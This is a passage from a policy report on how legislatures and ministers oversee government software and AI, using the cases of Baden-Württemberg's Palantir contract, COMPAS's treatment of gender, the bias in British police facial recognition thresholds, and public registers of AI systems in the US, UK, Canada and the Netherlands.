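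In his opening statement, Professor Kothe, who spoke for the state's lawyers' association, compared parliament to a town that has promised an investor by contract that it will pass a suitable zoning plan. German courts have treated such plans as invalid for 60 years. Kothe thought that a law should normally set the requirements for police software before the police buy it, and that in this case the software had come before the law.

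The comparison is limited because parliament had promised Palantir nothing, and the ministry could not promise a law on its behalf. Julia Goll of the FDP, who shared much of Kothe's criticism of the order of events, pointed out that the bill allowed automated analysis in general and did not mention Palantir. Berger expected the police to use other products under the same law. In that sense, parliament decided freely whether to allow automated analysis but had much less say over which product the police would use.

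Parliament passed the law on 12 November 2025 by a large majority. Johann Justus Vasel, a law professor who broadly praised the bill, had noted at the hearing that it did not restrict the methods of analysis. The ban on AI therefore rests mainly on a cabinet decision, which a later cabinet could probably lift without asking parliament.

### What a refusal would have cost

Critics said the contract had forced parliament's decision, but its published terms support them only in part. By the time of the hearing, the state had paid Palantir nothing. Licence fees start when Palantir installs the system, and the state then pays them quarterly in advance. The police have no duty to use the software, and the contract ends after five years, whenever they start using it. So the state had not already spent the €25 million when parliament considered the matter in November 2025.

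The state had promised €25 million. Binder asked whether Palantir would have to wait for its money if parliament never passed the law, and Berger said it would not. The fees fall due once Palantir has demonstrably done everything needed for the police to run the system, and the state cannot delay payment by looking for further faults. If parliament had refused to pass the law, the state would still have had to pay for software the police could not lawfully use.

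Baden-Württemberg could not simply cancel its Palantir contract, which had no exit clause, according to heise online's *Baden-Württemberg decides on the use of Palantir*. German law generally lets either side end a long-running contract for a compelling reason, but a change of political mind would hardly count as one. The SPD accepted that leaving might be expensive. Its resolution, printed in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Entschließungsanträge* (2025), asked the government to use every legal way out and to keep the financial damage as small as possible.

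Delay also costs money, although how much is unclear. In July 2026, 16 of the contract's 60 months had passed and the police were still not using the software. If they start in January 2027 and the state owes the full €25 million, each month of use would cost about €650,000, compared with about €420,000 if they had started at signing. If the state pays only for the quarters after installation, it may owe less than €25 million. In the July debate, Boris Weirauch of the SPD asked the government what taxpayers would pay in the end, and got no figure.

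The state spends tens of billions of euros a year, so a determined majority could have written off the €25 million commitment. The majority would have had more trouble explaining to voters why the state was paying for police software that its parliament had forbidden the police to use.

### The Greens' vote and the contract that stayed

The Greens are the best test of whether the contract changed anyone's choice, because they wanted the police to have automated analysis but did not want Palantir to supply it. The CDU wanted the software anyway, and the FDP supported its purpose.

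The Greens in Baden-Württemberg adopted a resolution, *Für europäische Unabhängigkeit und digitale Souveränität* (2025), at their conference in December 2025. It rejected the police's use of Palantir's software and said the CDU-led ministry had signed the contract without Green consent. The party wanted the police to stop using the software as soon as possible, with no extension after 2030. The local branch's motion had gone further and demanded an end to the contract. The party's executive had approved the milder text on 12 November, the day parliament passed the law.

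The Greens had an unusually good chance to act on this when their candidate, Cem Özdemir, became premier after the 2026 state election. He had said during the campaign that he wanted to stop the use of the software. The SPD asked what had come of this and whether the government had told Palantir that it wanted to leave the contract early. The government replied in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einführung der Palantir-Software in der Landesverwaltung Baden-Württemberg* (2026), pointing to the July 2025 cabinet decision not to extend the contract and the coalition's aim of a European alternative by 2030. It did not mention any attempt to leave early.

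On 23 July 2026 the SPD moved to end the introduction of the software and ensure that the police never used it. The Green speaker, Pascal Haggenmüller, said his party did not really want this supplier. "Nevertheless, we now have the contract," he said, so they had to see how to use the software within limits. The motion lost by 14 votes to 95, with 28 abstentions. All 45 Greens who voted opposed it.

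That is close to an admission that the contract bound the Greens, but they had other reasons to keep it. They govern with the CDU, and ending the contract might have ended the coalition. They also believed that the police needed the capability soon, and the government said that no other product could provide it in time. The contract probably had little effect on whether the police got automated analysis but a large effect on who supplied it, and the Greens' objection was to the supplier.

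Officials had signed the contract early because the price was about to rise and the need was urgent. Sixteen months later, urgency was still an argument for keeping it. Reiner Moser, a state secretary in the interior ministry, told parliament he would not want to explain an attack that the police could have prevented with the information they held. Weirauch answered that the software was not yet running, so nobody could use it to prevent an attack.

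### Whether the state can leave in 2030

The decision not to extend the contract costs nothing today, and a future cabinet could reverse it because the contract still includes the options to extend. Its choice will depend largely on whether another product is ready.

Michael Waidner, who heads a Fraunhofer research institute that checked Palantir's code for Bavaria, told the hearing that changing supplier is hard because most of the work is getting the data in. The police have to describe the data from every source, much of it unstructured text such as interview notes, in terms the software can handle, and they would have to do this again for a new system. He expected the second time to be much cheaper, though still laborious, because the police would already have sorted out their own data. Christian Gehring of the CDU made a similar argument for carrying on, that the connections built for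 Palantir will help with its successor.

In replies to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the ministry has given two accounts of how much the police depend on Palantir. It first said the police could not operate such complex products without the company's support when needed. Two weeks later, it said that running the software in police data centres prevents structural dependence. The later claim is fair as far as the location of the data goes, but the earlier one is the one that matters if the police want to stop using Palantir.

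Buying from the market leader can also weaken the alternatives. Waidner recalled that secunet, a German security company, had announced a rival product about two years earlier and then dropped it because no public body had promised to use it. There are few police forces in the world to sell to. He thought a new system could be built within five years, but would cost much more than Germany's police pay Palantir each year.

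By July 2026 the state had signed no contracts for a European replacement. It was relying first on the joint federal and state programme, which planned to combine separate modules, with a partnership with Airbus and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group, as a fallback. Strobl had estimated that a competition for such a product would take about a year. If the police then needed another 16 months to connect it, which is less time than they have needed for Palantir's, the competition would have to begin by about November 2027 for the replacement to be ready before the contract ends. If it began later, the cabinet in office in 2030 would have to choose between an extension and a gap in service, and the minister could truthfully say that no replacement was ready.

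### Who owned the contract

| Office-holder | Knew | Approved | Can reverse | Must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet, September 2024 | That the police would get a platform, though perhaps not whose | The platform | Yes, until the signature | Yes |
| Interior minister, early 2025 | Disputed | His ministry did, but his own part is unclear | Yes, then only at the cost of the contract | Yes |
| Parliament, autumn 2025 | The outline of the contract, but not its text | Money beforehand, according to Berger, and the law afterwards | It could refuse the law but not the bill | Yes, to voters |
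| Government since 2026 | Yes | Inherited the contract and kept it | Not early without cost, but it can let the contract end | Yes |

This is a much better record than the secret use of Clearview in Alameda. Politicians chose the goal, budgeted for it, debated it in public and eventually passed a law. The weak point is the five months between the October 2024 letter and the signature, when the choice of supplier could still be challenged at no cost but only officials are certain to have known what was happening.

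The choice of supplier was foreseeably political, because many Greens regard the American company's founder, Peter Thiel, as an enemy of democracy. The government's defenders can say that a cabinet should set a goal and leave specialists to find a product and negotiate a good price. But if the police headquarters had named the supplier to the cabinet in October 2024, the coalition could have argued about it then, with five months left before the price rose.

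### North Rhine-Westphalia

The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia has used Palantir's software for years. Its contract was due to end in autumn 2026, and by July the state was running a Europe-wide competition for a successor. In June its interior minister, Herbert Reul, had spoken in favour of a European alternative, according to a Deutschlandfunk headline that the SPD cited in its questions. Any suitable company could bid, presumably including Palantir, so the state could still end up with the same supplier.

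North Rhine-Westphalia's detectives know the software and have their data in it, so a change will disrupt their work, but the state will owe Palantir nothing once the contract ends. In Baden-Württemberg, nobody had come to rely on the software by July 2026, so that would have been the least disruptive time to drop it, but the contract made it one of the most expensive. A minister in either state who wanted a different supplier would have to hold a competition and pay for the move. In 2026, a minister in Baden-Württemberg would probably also have had to keep paying Palantir until 2030.

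## How specifications and settings make policy

The Palantir contract in Baden-Württemberg started an argument, partly because the company is famous. Agencies also make choices when they write a system's specification and adjust its settings, but hardly anyone outside the project hears about them. These choices can matter more to the people affected than who the supplier is.

### Policy inside a purchase

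*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) argues that American agencies often make policy when they buy machine-learning systems, but handle the purchase as if they were buying goods. The policy choices it identifies are what the system optimises, the target it predicts, the kind of model, the training data, and how staff work with the results. A benefits office buying a fraud tool would face all of these choices.

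Optimising a fraud-detection tool means deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. If the designers count a missed fraud as ten times worse than investigating an honest claimant, the tool should flag anyone whose chance of fraud is above 1 in 11. If they count the two mistakes as equally bad, it should flag only people who are more likely than not to be cheating. Nobody can observe fraud directly, so a supplier might use past overpayments instead, and the tool would then learn to find people who make mistakes on forms. A complex model may catch more fraud than a simple scorecard, but leave caseworkers unable to tell claimants why it flagged them. Records of past investigations will overrepresent the neighbourhoods that investigators used to visit. And if staff have to write a justification whenever they ignore a warning, most will probably go along with it.

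American procurement law covers almost none of the policy choices made in specifications and settings, because it is mainly about price and fairness to bidders. Mulligan and Bamberger call the attitude behind this a "procurement mindset". They cite a 2019 tender in which the US health department, buying AI services for a range of agencies, described the contract as "the next logical step" in bringing the technology into all phases of government operations.

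The article summarized in The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* proposes that agencies handle important design choices more like regulations, with expert reasons, a public record and a chance for politicians to object. Agencies would do the same for systems that keep learning in use, since these can change policy again later. According to the summary, the proposal exempts systems that only affect an agency's internal work.

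### How a risk score counted gender

The main example is COMPAS, a program that Wisconsin bought from Northpointe. It estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime, and judges saw its scores at sentencing. Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen his score, challenged its use, partly because the program took gender into account. Wisconsin's Supreme Court does not let judges use gender as a sentencing factor.

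The state said it gave men and women the same assessment, then compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender. Suppose a man and a woman give identical answers, and their raw score is higher than 60% of men's scores and 80% of women's. If each group is divided into ten equal bands, he would be in the seventh and she would be in the ninth. A judge who read the bands as a direct measure of risk would think she was more dangerous. Using one scale for everyone would put them in the same band, but it would still overstate her risk if women reoffend less often than men with the same answers. There is a case for either method, and some people would leave gender out altogether.

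The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016 and accepted that accounting for gender made the score more accurate. Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, conceded that the use of gender in such assessments was "a serious constitutional question", but advised the justices not to hear this case because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. The court declined to hear it in 2017.

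Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence, in the court record or elsewhere, that Wisconsin had considered the question when it bought the program, and they concluded that the state had left the decision to the company. Officials may have considered it without leaving a record. But a 2012 report on the state's courts had offered draft national standards as a model "should the state of Wisconsin wish to develop them", which suggests that the state had none of its own.

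### Agencies that could not explain their own systems

Wisconsin was not unusual. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman requested public records about six prediction programs used by 42 agencies in 23 states. Mulligan and Bamberger report that only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could supply both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Of the sixteen courts asked about a risk tool other than COMPAS, only one provided any information, and most of the others said that the law exempted them.

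An agency that refuses a records request may still know how its system works, so the refusals are weak evidence of ignorance. It is more worrying that most of the agencies' own papers indicated that they had no access to the algorithm or the model's design. Most also had no record of what problem the program was supposed to solve or how they would measure success. Officials in that position could not have told a politician the program's target or error rates, even if asked.

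In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis used Dutch student grants and traffic fines to describe how computers had changed officials' work. Officials once judged each case themselves. Later they worked through screens that guided their decisions, and eventually the computer settled most cases without them. Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had moved from these officials to the people who designed the system and translated the law into code.

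The Dutch systems followed written rules, so a lawyer could in principle compare the code with the statute. With machine learning there may be no rule to compare the code with, because no statute specifies how likely fraud must be before an office stops a payment. Moving discretion from clerks to designers can still help politicians, because an auditor can test one setting more easily than the judgement of hundreds of clerks.

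### The match threshold on Britain's police database

British police officers review the results of facial recognition searches, but a setting determines which faces they see. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs. Officers can search the database for faces similar to one in a security camera still, and forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software scores how closely each photograph matches the still and returns those that score above a match threshold. Lowering the threshold makes a search more likely to return the right person, but also more likely to return the wrong people.

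The Home Office, the interior ministry, buys the facial recognition algorithm. It switched to a new version in 2021 and tested it the next year. The new version returned seven times as many correct matches, but it gave more false ones for women and its performance varied between racial groups, so officials had some warning by 2022. Wilding and Boffey report the test results in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian.

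The Home Office later commissioned a more thorough test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for pictures of women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a threshold high enough to reduce the bias significantly. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the following month the council went back to the old threshold. Wilding and Boffey found in the council's documents that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%.

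The laboratory published the system's false positive rates, which measure how often it wrongly matches people who are not in the database. Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT that the rates were 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rates depend on the setting. At some settings, according to Wilding and Boffey, the system wrongly matched Black women almost 100 times as often as white women.

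### What 1,000 searches show

Out of 1,000 searches, 560 returned at least one face at the lower threshold and 140 did at the higher one. To judge the change, the police chiefs needed to know how many of the 420 searches that returned a face only at the lower threshold had found the person officers were looking for. The published figures include every search that returned a face, whether or not it was the right person.

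The two invented cases below both fit the published figures:

| | Right person found, lower threshold | Only strangers, lower threshold | Right person found, higher threshold | Only strangers, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suspects are in the database | 149 | 411 | 120 | 20 |
| Many suspects are in the database | 446 | 114 | 135 | 5 |

If few suspects are in the database, the higher threshold misses 29 of them and avoids 391 searches that return only strangers, which is about 13 searches avoided for every suspect missed. If many suspects are in it, the higher threshold misses 311 and avoids only 109 such searches. Most people would probably choose the higher threshold in the first case and hesitate in the second.

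The Home Office says that at the police's setting the algorithm found the right person in over 99% of test searches when that person was in the database. This figure doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't show how often the person is in the database.

Even with the missing number, somebody would have to decide how many strangers the police may look into for each suspect they find, and whether it matters that those strangers are disproportionately Black or Asian. The police chiefs knew they were making this kind of choice. They acknowledged in their documents that the higher threshold significantly reduced the bias but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and they chose the leads over the reduction in bias.

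A low threshold is easy to defend in a murder inquiry, where a detective loses a few minutes looking at the wrong faces but might miss the killer with a higher one. It is harder to defend for shoplifting. Police could set a low threshold for violent crime and a high one for everything else, which would keep some of the benefit of both.

### What ministers knew

Policing minister Sarah Jones told Parliament in a written answer that the Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024 and that its ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024 (Jones 2026, *Police*). Britain changed government in July, between those dates. Another Home Office minister gave the House of Lords the same date for when ministers heard, but said that officials only agreed the testing contracts in March 2024 (Hanson 2025, *Biometrics*). Some of the findings must therefore have arrived later.

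Ministers therefore learned of the bias at about the time the police chiefs went back to the lower threshold. Neither answer mentions the changes to the threshold, so it is unclear whether ministers knew about them. Hanson told the Lords that independent testing helps to ensure police use "settings where statistically significant bias is reduced to negligible levels". The police chiefs had adopted such a setting but dropped it more than a year earlier.

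The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias about 14 months after the police chiefs did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, the ICO said it had found out only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. It called this "disappointing" and asked the Home Office for urgent clarity.

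| Decision | Knew | Approved | Can reverse | Must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How COMPAS counts gender: Wisconsin's politicians | No sign that they did | No sign that they did | Yes, by dropping the program | Yes |
| Raising the threshold, 2024: Home Office ministers | Probably not | No sign that they did | Probably | Yes |
| Lowering it again, 2024: Home Office ministers | Of the bias, from October, but perhaps not of the threshold | No sign that they did | Probably | Yes |
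| Using the system since December 2025: Home Office ministers | Yes | Apparently, by leaving it in use | Probably | Yes |

British ministers are reluctant to direct police operations, and the police chiefs could have called the threshold an operational matter. Still, the Home Office pays for the algorithm and runs the database jointly with the police chiefs' council, so it had plenty of influence. The council's lead on facial recognition has said that elected police commissioners and mayors provide oversight, but each of them oversees one force, and the council's order applied nationally.

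### The official replies

The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that it took the findings seriously, had bought a new algorithm without significant bias, and had people involved at every step. A trained operator and then an investigating officer look at each possible match, and they are supposed to find other evidence before acting on it. The police also reissued their training and guidance. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

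This is a reasonable defence if officers really check, but nobody has published how many people officers questioned because of a false match. The MP asked Jones whether anyone had estimated the number of misidentifications. She gave no estimate, but said the government had asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected people.

The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some officers had relied too heavily on possible matches without enough checks and that forces did not always record their searches, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. If forces keep incomplete records, their reports of no wrongful arrests are weaker evidence that none occurred. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so some people who could be falsely matched should not have been in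 the database.

Police forces ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them, about 216,000, returned at least one possible match. At the higher threshold's 14% rate, about 41,000 would have done so. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but the 74% rate makes the higher one very unlikely.

In December 2025 the Home Office expected the new algorithm to become operational in 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, says that forces will be able to introduce it from 2027. It also promises a specific law, compulsory independent testing for bias and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force using the technology, but does not say who will choose match thresholds. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026),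 the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plan but asks who will judge whether each use is acceptable and how national standards will emerge.

### Leaving settings to the experts

Many officials would say that settings are technical and that politicians should keep away from them, and there are good reasons for this view. Few ministers know what a similarity score means, and a home secretary who could change the threshold would be tempted to lower it after a notorious murder. Experts also did well at the start of this case, when scientists measured the bias and the police chiefs' first response was to reduce it.

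Police use of live facial recognition, where cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, shows the limits of expertise. Most forces used a threshold of 0.64, which followed tests by the National Physical Laboratory. Essex and Suffolk, which had a different algorithm, used 0.55, citing tests by the University of Cambridge, according to PoliticsHome's *Home Office Not Monitoring How Police Use Live Facial Recognition*. Because the algorithms differed, 0.55 was not necessarily laxer. The Home Office kept no record of which force used which setting, saying that forces published them on their websites. Essex later paused its cameras after finding possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

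Suffolk's policy allows the officer in charge to set the match threshold below 0.55 in special circumstances, such as a search for suspects after a terrorist attack. The software is no more accurate in those circumstances. The police would accept more false matches because they think the danger justifies it, which is a judgement about what the public should put up with.

*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) separates administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, where nobody has properly decided how to weigh competing values. Setting a system's match threshold involves both administrative and political work. Scientists can measure how many people the system wrongly matches at each setting, and no minister should overrule them on that. But scientists' training does not qualify them to decide how many wrong matches are acceptable.

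Better engineering cannot always remove the choice either. With the old algorithm, a single threshold for everyone meant more false matches for Black people than for white people. A separate threshold for each group might even out the errors, but the police would then be openly applying different standards by race. The new algorithm may largely avoid this dilemma, but until it arrives someone has to choose between a single threshold and separate ones.

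### When a setting is a political choice

Mulligan and Bamberger borrow two questions from American administrative law, as The Regulatory Review explains. They ask whether a design choice limits what the agency can decide later and whether it has legal consequences. These questions work for a score that automatically stops a benefit payment, but less well for the police database. The threshold does limit officers, who never see a face that scores below it. But a match has no legal effect because it only gives officers a lead to check, even though it can result in detectives questioning someone at home.

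A setting is a political choice if experts who agreed on all the measurements could still reasonably disagree about it, because changing it would help some people at the expense of others, and if the harm to those who lose could be serious. The police threshold and the treatment of gender in COMPAS both meet this test. In a program that reads scanned letters, the setting that sends unclear ones to a human reader normally doesn't, since everyone wants the letters read correctly at a sensible cost. It would meet the test if people with shaky handwriting were waiting an extra month for their money.

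One weakness of the test is that the person applying it will usually be an official, and an official who wants to avoid a fuss can say the harm isn't serious. The test also requires measurements, and an agency that has never measured its errors by race or sex won't know there is anything to disagree about.

As with the limit on wrongly investigating honest claimants, a minister could decide what results are acceptable and leave analysts to find a setting that achieves them. For the police database, the minister might accept ten searches that return only strangers for each suspect found, but only in cases of violent crime. Officials could put the question to the minister in an impact assessment or a short note. In October 2024, they would have had to tell the minister that the lower threshold returned faces in 420 more searches out of every 1,000, that nobody had published how many of those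 were right, and that the mistakes fell mostly on women, younger people and ethnic minorities. A home secretary might well have chosen the lower threshold too, but would then have had to defend it in Parliament.

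## What ministers and legislatures can find out

Home Office ministers already knew that the police database existed, and officials told them about its bias. With many AI systems, a politician would first have to find out that the system exists, most obviously from an official list. The United States, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands publish lists of government AI systems, and Australian agencies each publish a general statement about their use of AI. In principle, a legislator could inspect every agency from a desk, so police-patrol oversight (looking for problems without waiting for complaints) would take very little effort. But agencies write the entries themselves, so they can list only what somebody in the agency knew about, recognised as AI and chose to report.

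### The American inventory

American federal agencies must publish a use-case inventory every year, an official list of the AI systems they report using. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, compares the inventories for 2023 to 2025. It reports that 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses in 2025, 69% more than the year before. *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), a Government Executive news report on the same inventory, gives 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, a rise of 105%. The growth rates differ because the news report starts from 1,757 uses in 2024 and the Brookings figures start from roughly 2,130. It is less clear why the agency counts differ. A member of Congress who asked how many agencies had reported using AI in 2025 could be told either 41 or 56.

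Agencies must also report on testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals for high-impact uses, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. They listed 445 of these uses in 2025, about 12% of the total. Brookings found that the entries for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the additional information.

One missing answer is enough to make an entry incomplete, so agencies may have tested many of the systems with incomplete entries. Timing may also explain some of the missing answers. FedScoop (2026) reported that the deadline for publishing inventories moved to 28 January 2026 after a government shutdown, and agencies had until April to put some of the safeguards in place. Still, a legislator who picked a deployed high-impact system at random would have had less than a 15% chance of finding a complete entry.

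The label changed between the two years. The Biden administration asked agencies to flag systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, while the Trump administration asks about systems that are "the principal basis" for them. If an officer reads a risk score, a case file and an interview note before deciding, the score may well influence the decision significantly without being its principal basis.

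Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two inventories by agency and name. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. One of the uses that lost the label was machine learning that sorts threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, agencies said they removed the label because the system was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained the label.

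Agencies downgraded only about 15% of the flagged uses that Brookings could match. But Brookings could not match about 144 of the 351 uses that agencies flagged in 2024. Many entries have no permanent identifier, so a reader cannot tell whether agencies retired those systems, renamed them or stopped treating them as risky.

### What the inventory leaves out

Agencies did not list AI tools deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit that President Trump set up in early 2025. The President openly backed that work, so it is a poor example of officials escaping his control. But agencies also answer to Congress, whose members could not have learned about the tools from the inventory.

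The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the questions for agencies' AI inventories. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), OMB told agencies to err on the side of inclusion, apart from some listed exclusions. Agencies must report a retired system in the next inventory but can then drop it. A committee investigating a tool three years after an agency retired it would have to know which old inventory to check.

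OMB also now asks for the supplier's name instead of contract numbers, according to FEDmanager's *OMB Issuing Updated Guidance on AI Use Cases*. This saves agencies some work but makes purchases harder for legislators to trace. With a contract number, a legislator can look up the price, the date and the office that placed the order, whereas a large supplier's name could match hundreds of contracts. OMB published its instructions in earlier years, but this time FedScoop had to obtain them. A congressional aide without a copy couldn't tell whether an agency was allowed to omit a system.

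An agency can use an AI system for months before its inventory is due. Immigration and border officers at the Department of Homeland Security began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people by their faces, in May 2025, according to the inventory entries that FedScoop examined. The inventory was not due until January 2026. The news site 404 Media had already revealed the app in June 2025, from leaked emails.

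The same department relied heavily on a procedure that lets an agency declare a use not high-impact even though it falls in a category, such as law enforcement or biometrics, that the rules presume to be high-impact. It updated its inventory in July 2026, more than three months after OMB's deadline. Tom Bowman, one of the outside experts whom FedScoop (2026) consulted, credited the department with revisiting the list instead of letting it "gather dust for a year". But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and its immigration enforcement agency had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards.

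### What auditors found missing

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compared the inventories of 20 civilian agencies, which listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, with OMB's instructions. Five agencies had given complete information about every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, and two had listed systems that they later decided were not AI. In another audit, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security did not verify its entries, and that one of the two cybersecurity systems on its list was not AI.

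Auditors can find a blank field by reading the inventory, but they need other sources to find a system that was left out. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, GAO's auditors tested the agency's internal inventory for gaps and contradictions, searched other documents for signs of AI and interviewed the officials responsible.

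In December 2024 the IRS published 49 of the 107 AI uses in its internal inventory, so a member of Congress who relied on the public list would have seen fewer than half. By June 2025 the inventory had 126 uses, and the IRS could keep 65 of them out of the public version because they were sensitive or counted as research.

Some systems took years to reach even the internal list. Staff began work in November 2022 on a tool that looks for possible insider threats among users of IRS systems, but it did not appear in the inventory until June 2025. The IRS had also built a system to help choose tax returns to audit for research, and two other units later used it to choose returns for audits aimed at tax evasion and error. All three uses shared one entry, which officials defended by saying the goals were similar. But the inventory count therefore did not show that the system had spread from research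 to enforcement, a change that matters to the taxpayers it selects.

The IRS had also left out of the inventory ID.me, a company that checks taxpayers' identities, partly by matching their faces. Officials told the auditors they were not aware that the company used AI, even though members of Congress from both parties had protested about its face matching in early 2022 and the IRS had promised to move away from it. Perhaps the officials knew about the face matching but did not think of it as AI. Public protest exposed the system about three years before the inventory did.

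The agency's criminal investigators had left several contracted tools that gather online information for building cases out of the inventory. They said OMB's earlier instructions were unclear about commercial products, and that listing the tools might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. The second worry is reasonable, but the auditors sensibly answered that the IRS could describe such tools in general terms in the main inventory and keep the details in a separate, restricted one.

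More contracted systems may be missing from the IRS's AI inventory. As of May 2025, procurement officials had not yet checked thousands of contract documents for AI. They had run some keyword searches using terms from OMB's guidance, but had not asked the agency's AI governance team what other terms to look for. The IRS already owned software that could search the full text of contracts, and had listed it in the inventory.

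GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on small business contracting, reports that the Small Business Administration published its first AI inventory in March 2026, although the requirement dates back to 2020. Officials could not explain the delay. The staff responsible had changed and left no documentation, so a committee could not have found out who had failed to file the inventory.

### Britain's transparency records

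Britain has no equivalent of the American inventory. In February 2026 Ian Murray, a technology minister, told Parliament that there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool" (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). In November 2026 a minister confirmed in an answer that the government does not centrally track which AI models departments use either.

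Britain has the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that departments must fill in and publish for certain tools. When an MP asked whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, Murray pointed to these records, which cover tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public (Parallel Parliament). The Public Accounts Committee complained in its March 2025 report that departments had published only 33 records by January. By 23 November 2026 there were 157.

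Nobody knows how many tools should have a record, so it is hard to say whether 157 is a good number. The American total of 3,611 is not a useful comparison, since it includes back-office systems that the British standard leaves out. The National Audit Office's 2024 report on AI in government found that 37% of the 87 departments and agencies that answered its survey had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes. The survey dates from autumn 2023, before most staff had an AI assistant on their computers.

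Murray said that the government enforces the standard through its controls on digital spending. A team that requests money for a tool within the standard's scope must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds. This gives officials a good opportunity to insist on a record, but they get only a promise at that stage. A free trial, or a feature that a supplier adds to existing software, may involve no request for money.

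MPs can also ask departments directly. In November 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative, asked the Department for Work and Pensions whether it used any open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) from a developer based in China. Eight days later a minister replied that it did not (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). Spencer asked the Foreign Office the same question, and a minister replied, also after eight days, that the department did not make Chinese open-weight generative models available to staff on its cloud platforms (UK Parliament, *China*, 2026).

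The second answer is narrower than the question. It does not cover non-generative models, models that run outside the cloud platforms, or suppliers' products that contain a Chinese model. There may be nothing to find, but an MP would need some technical knowledge to notice the gap and ask again.

These answers show that a department can find out about its own models within days if somebody asks. An MP who wanted an answer for all of government would have to send the question to each of about two dozen ministerial departments and then to their agencies. The MP would also have to think of the question first. Spencer could ask about Chinese models because they were already in the news, but no MP could have asked about a match threshold that nobody outside policing had heard of.

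The Public Accounts Committee can press harder, because its members question senior officials in person and the government has to reply to its recommendations. The government can still be slow to act on them. It delayed its date for carrying out the committee's recommendation on buying AI by eight months, to September 2026, according to correspondence summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026).

### Canada's first register

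Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries. They counted what agencies had put in each field, then sorted the descriptions by hand according to how each dealt with human judgement, office procedures and uncertainty.

The register lists only 42 of the more than 200 organisations in the federal government. Some of the others may have no AI, and a first edition will have gaps, but a reader can't tell which organisations have no AI and which have not filed. Three of the 23 American agencies that GAO examined in 2023 had reported having no AI uses, which is much more helpful to a legislator than leaving an agency off the list.

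About 86% of the Canadian systems are for internal use, according to Das and colleagues, and nearly a quarter of the register's entries do not specify what data the system uses. Systems that only staff use can still affect outsiders. For example, Canada's border agency has a name-matching tool that helps to flag high-risk travellers. Officers may stop travellers because of the tool, though travellers never see it. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register.

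Das and colleagues argue that the register presents AI as dependable equipment and leaves out the people who make it work. Entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret the results, and many mention no risks or limitations. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only the published text, so departments may have training and safeguards that the entries don't mention. A member of parliament reading the register would not be able to tell whether they do.

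### The Netherlands and Australia

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they had and compared their answers with the public algorithm register. The organisations reported 433 systems, including experiments, but only 5% of these were in the register. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use.

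The Dutch result is probably the clearest measure of how much a register can miss, although registration was not yet a legal duty. The auditors also relied on agencies to report their own systems, so an agency that did not know about a tool would have left it out of both the register and the survey. Inspecting systems closely takes far more work. In 2022 the same auditors examined nine Dutch government algorithms in depth and found that six failed to meet basic requirements.

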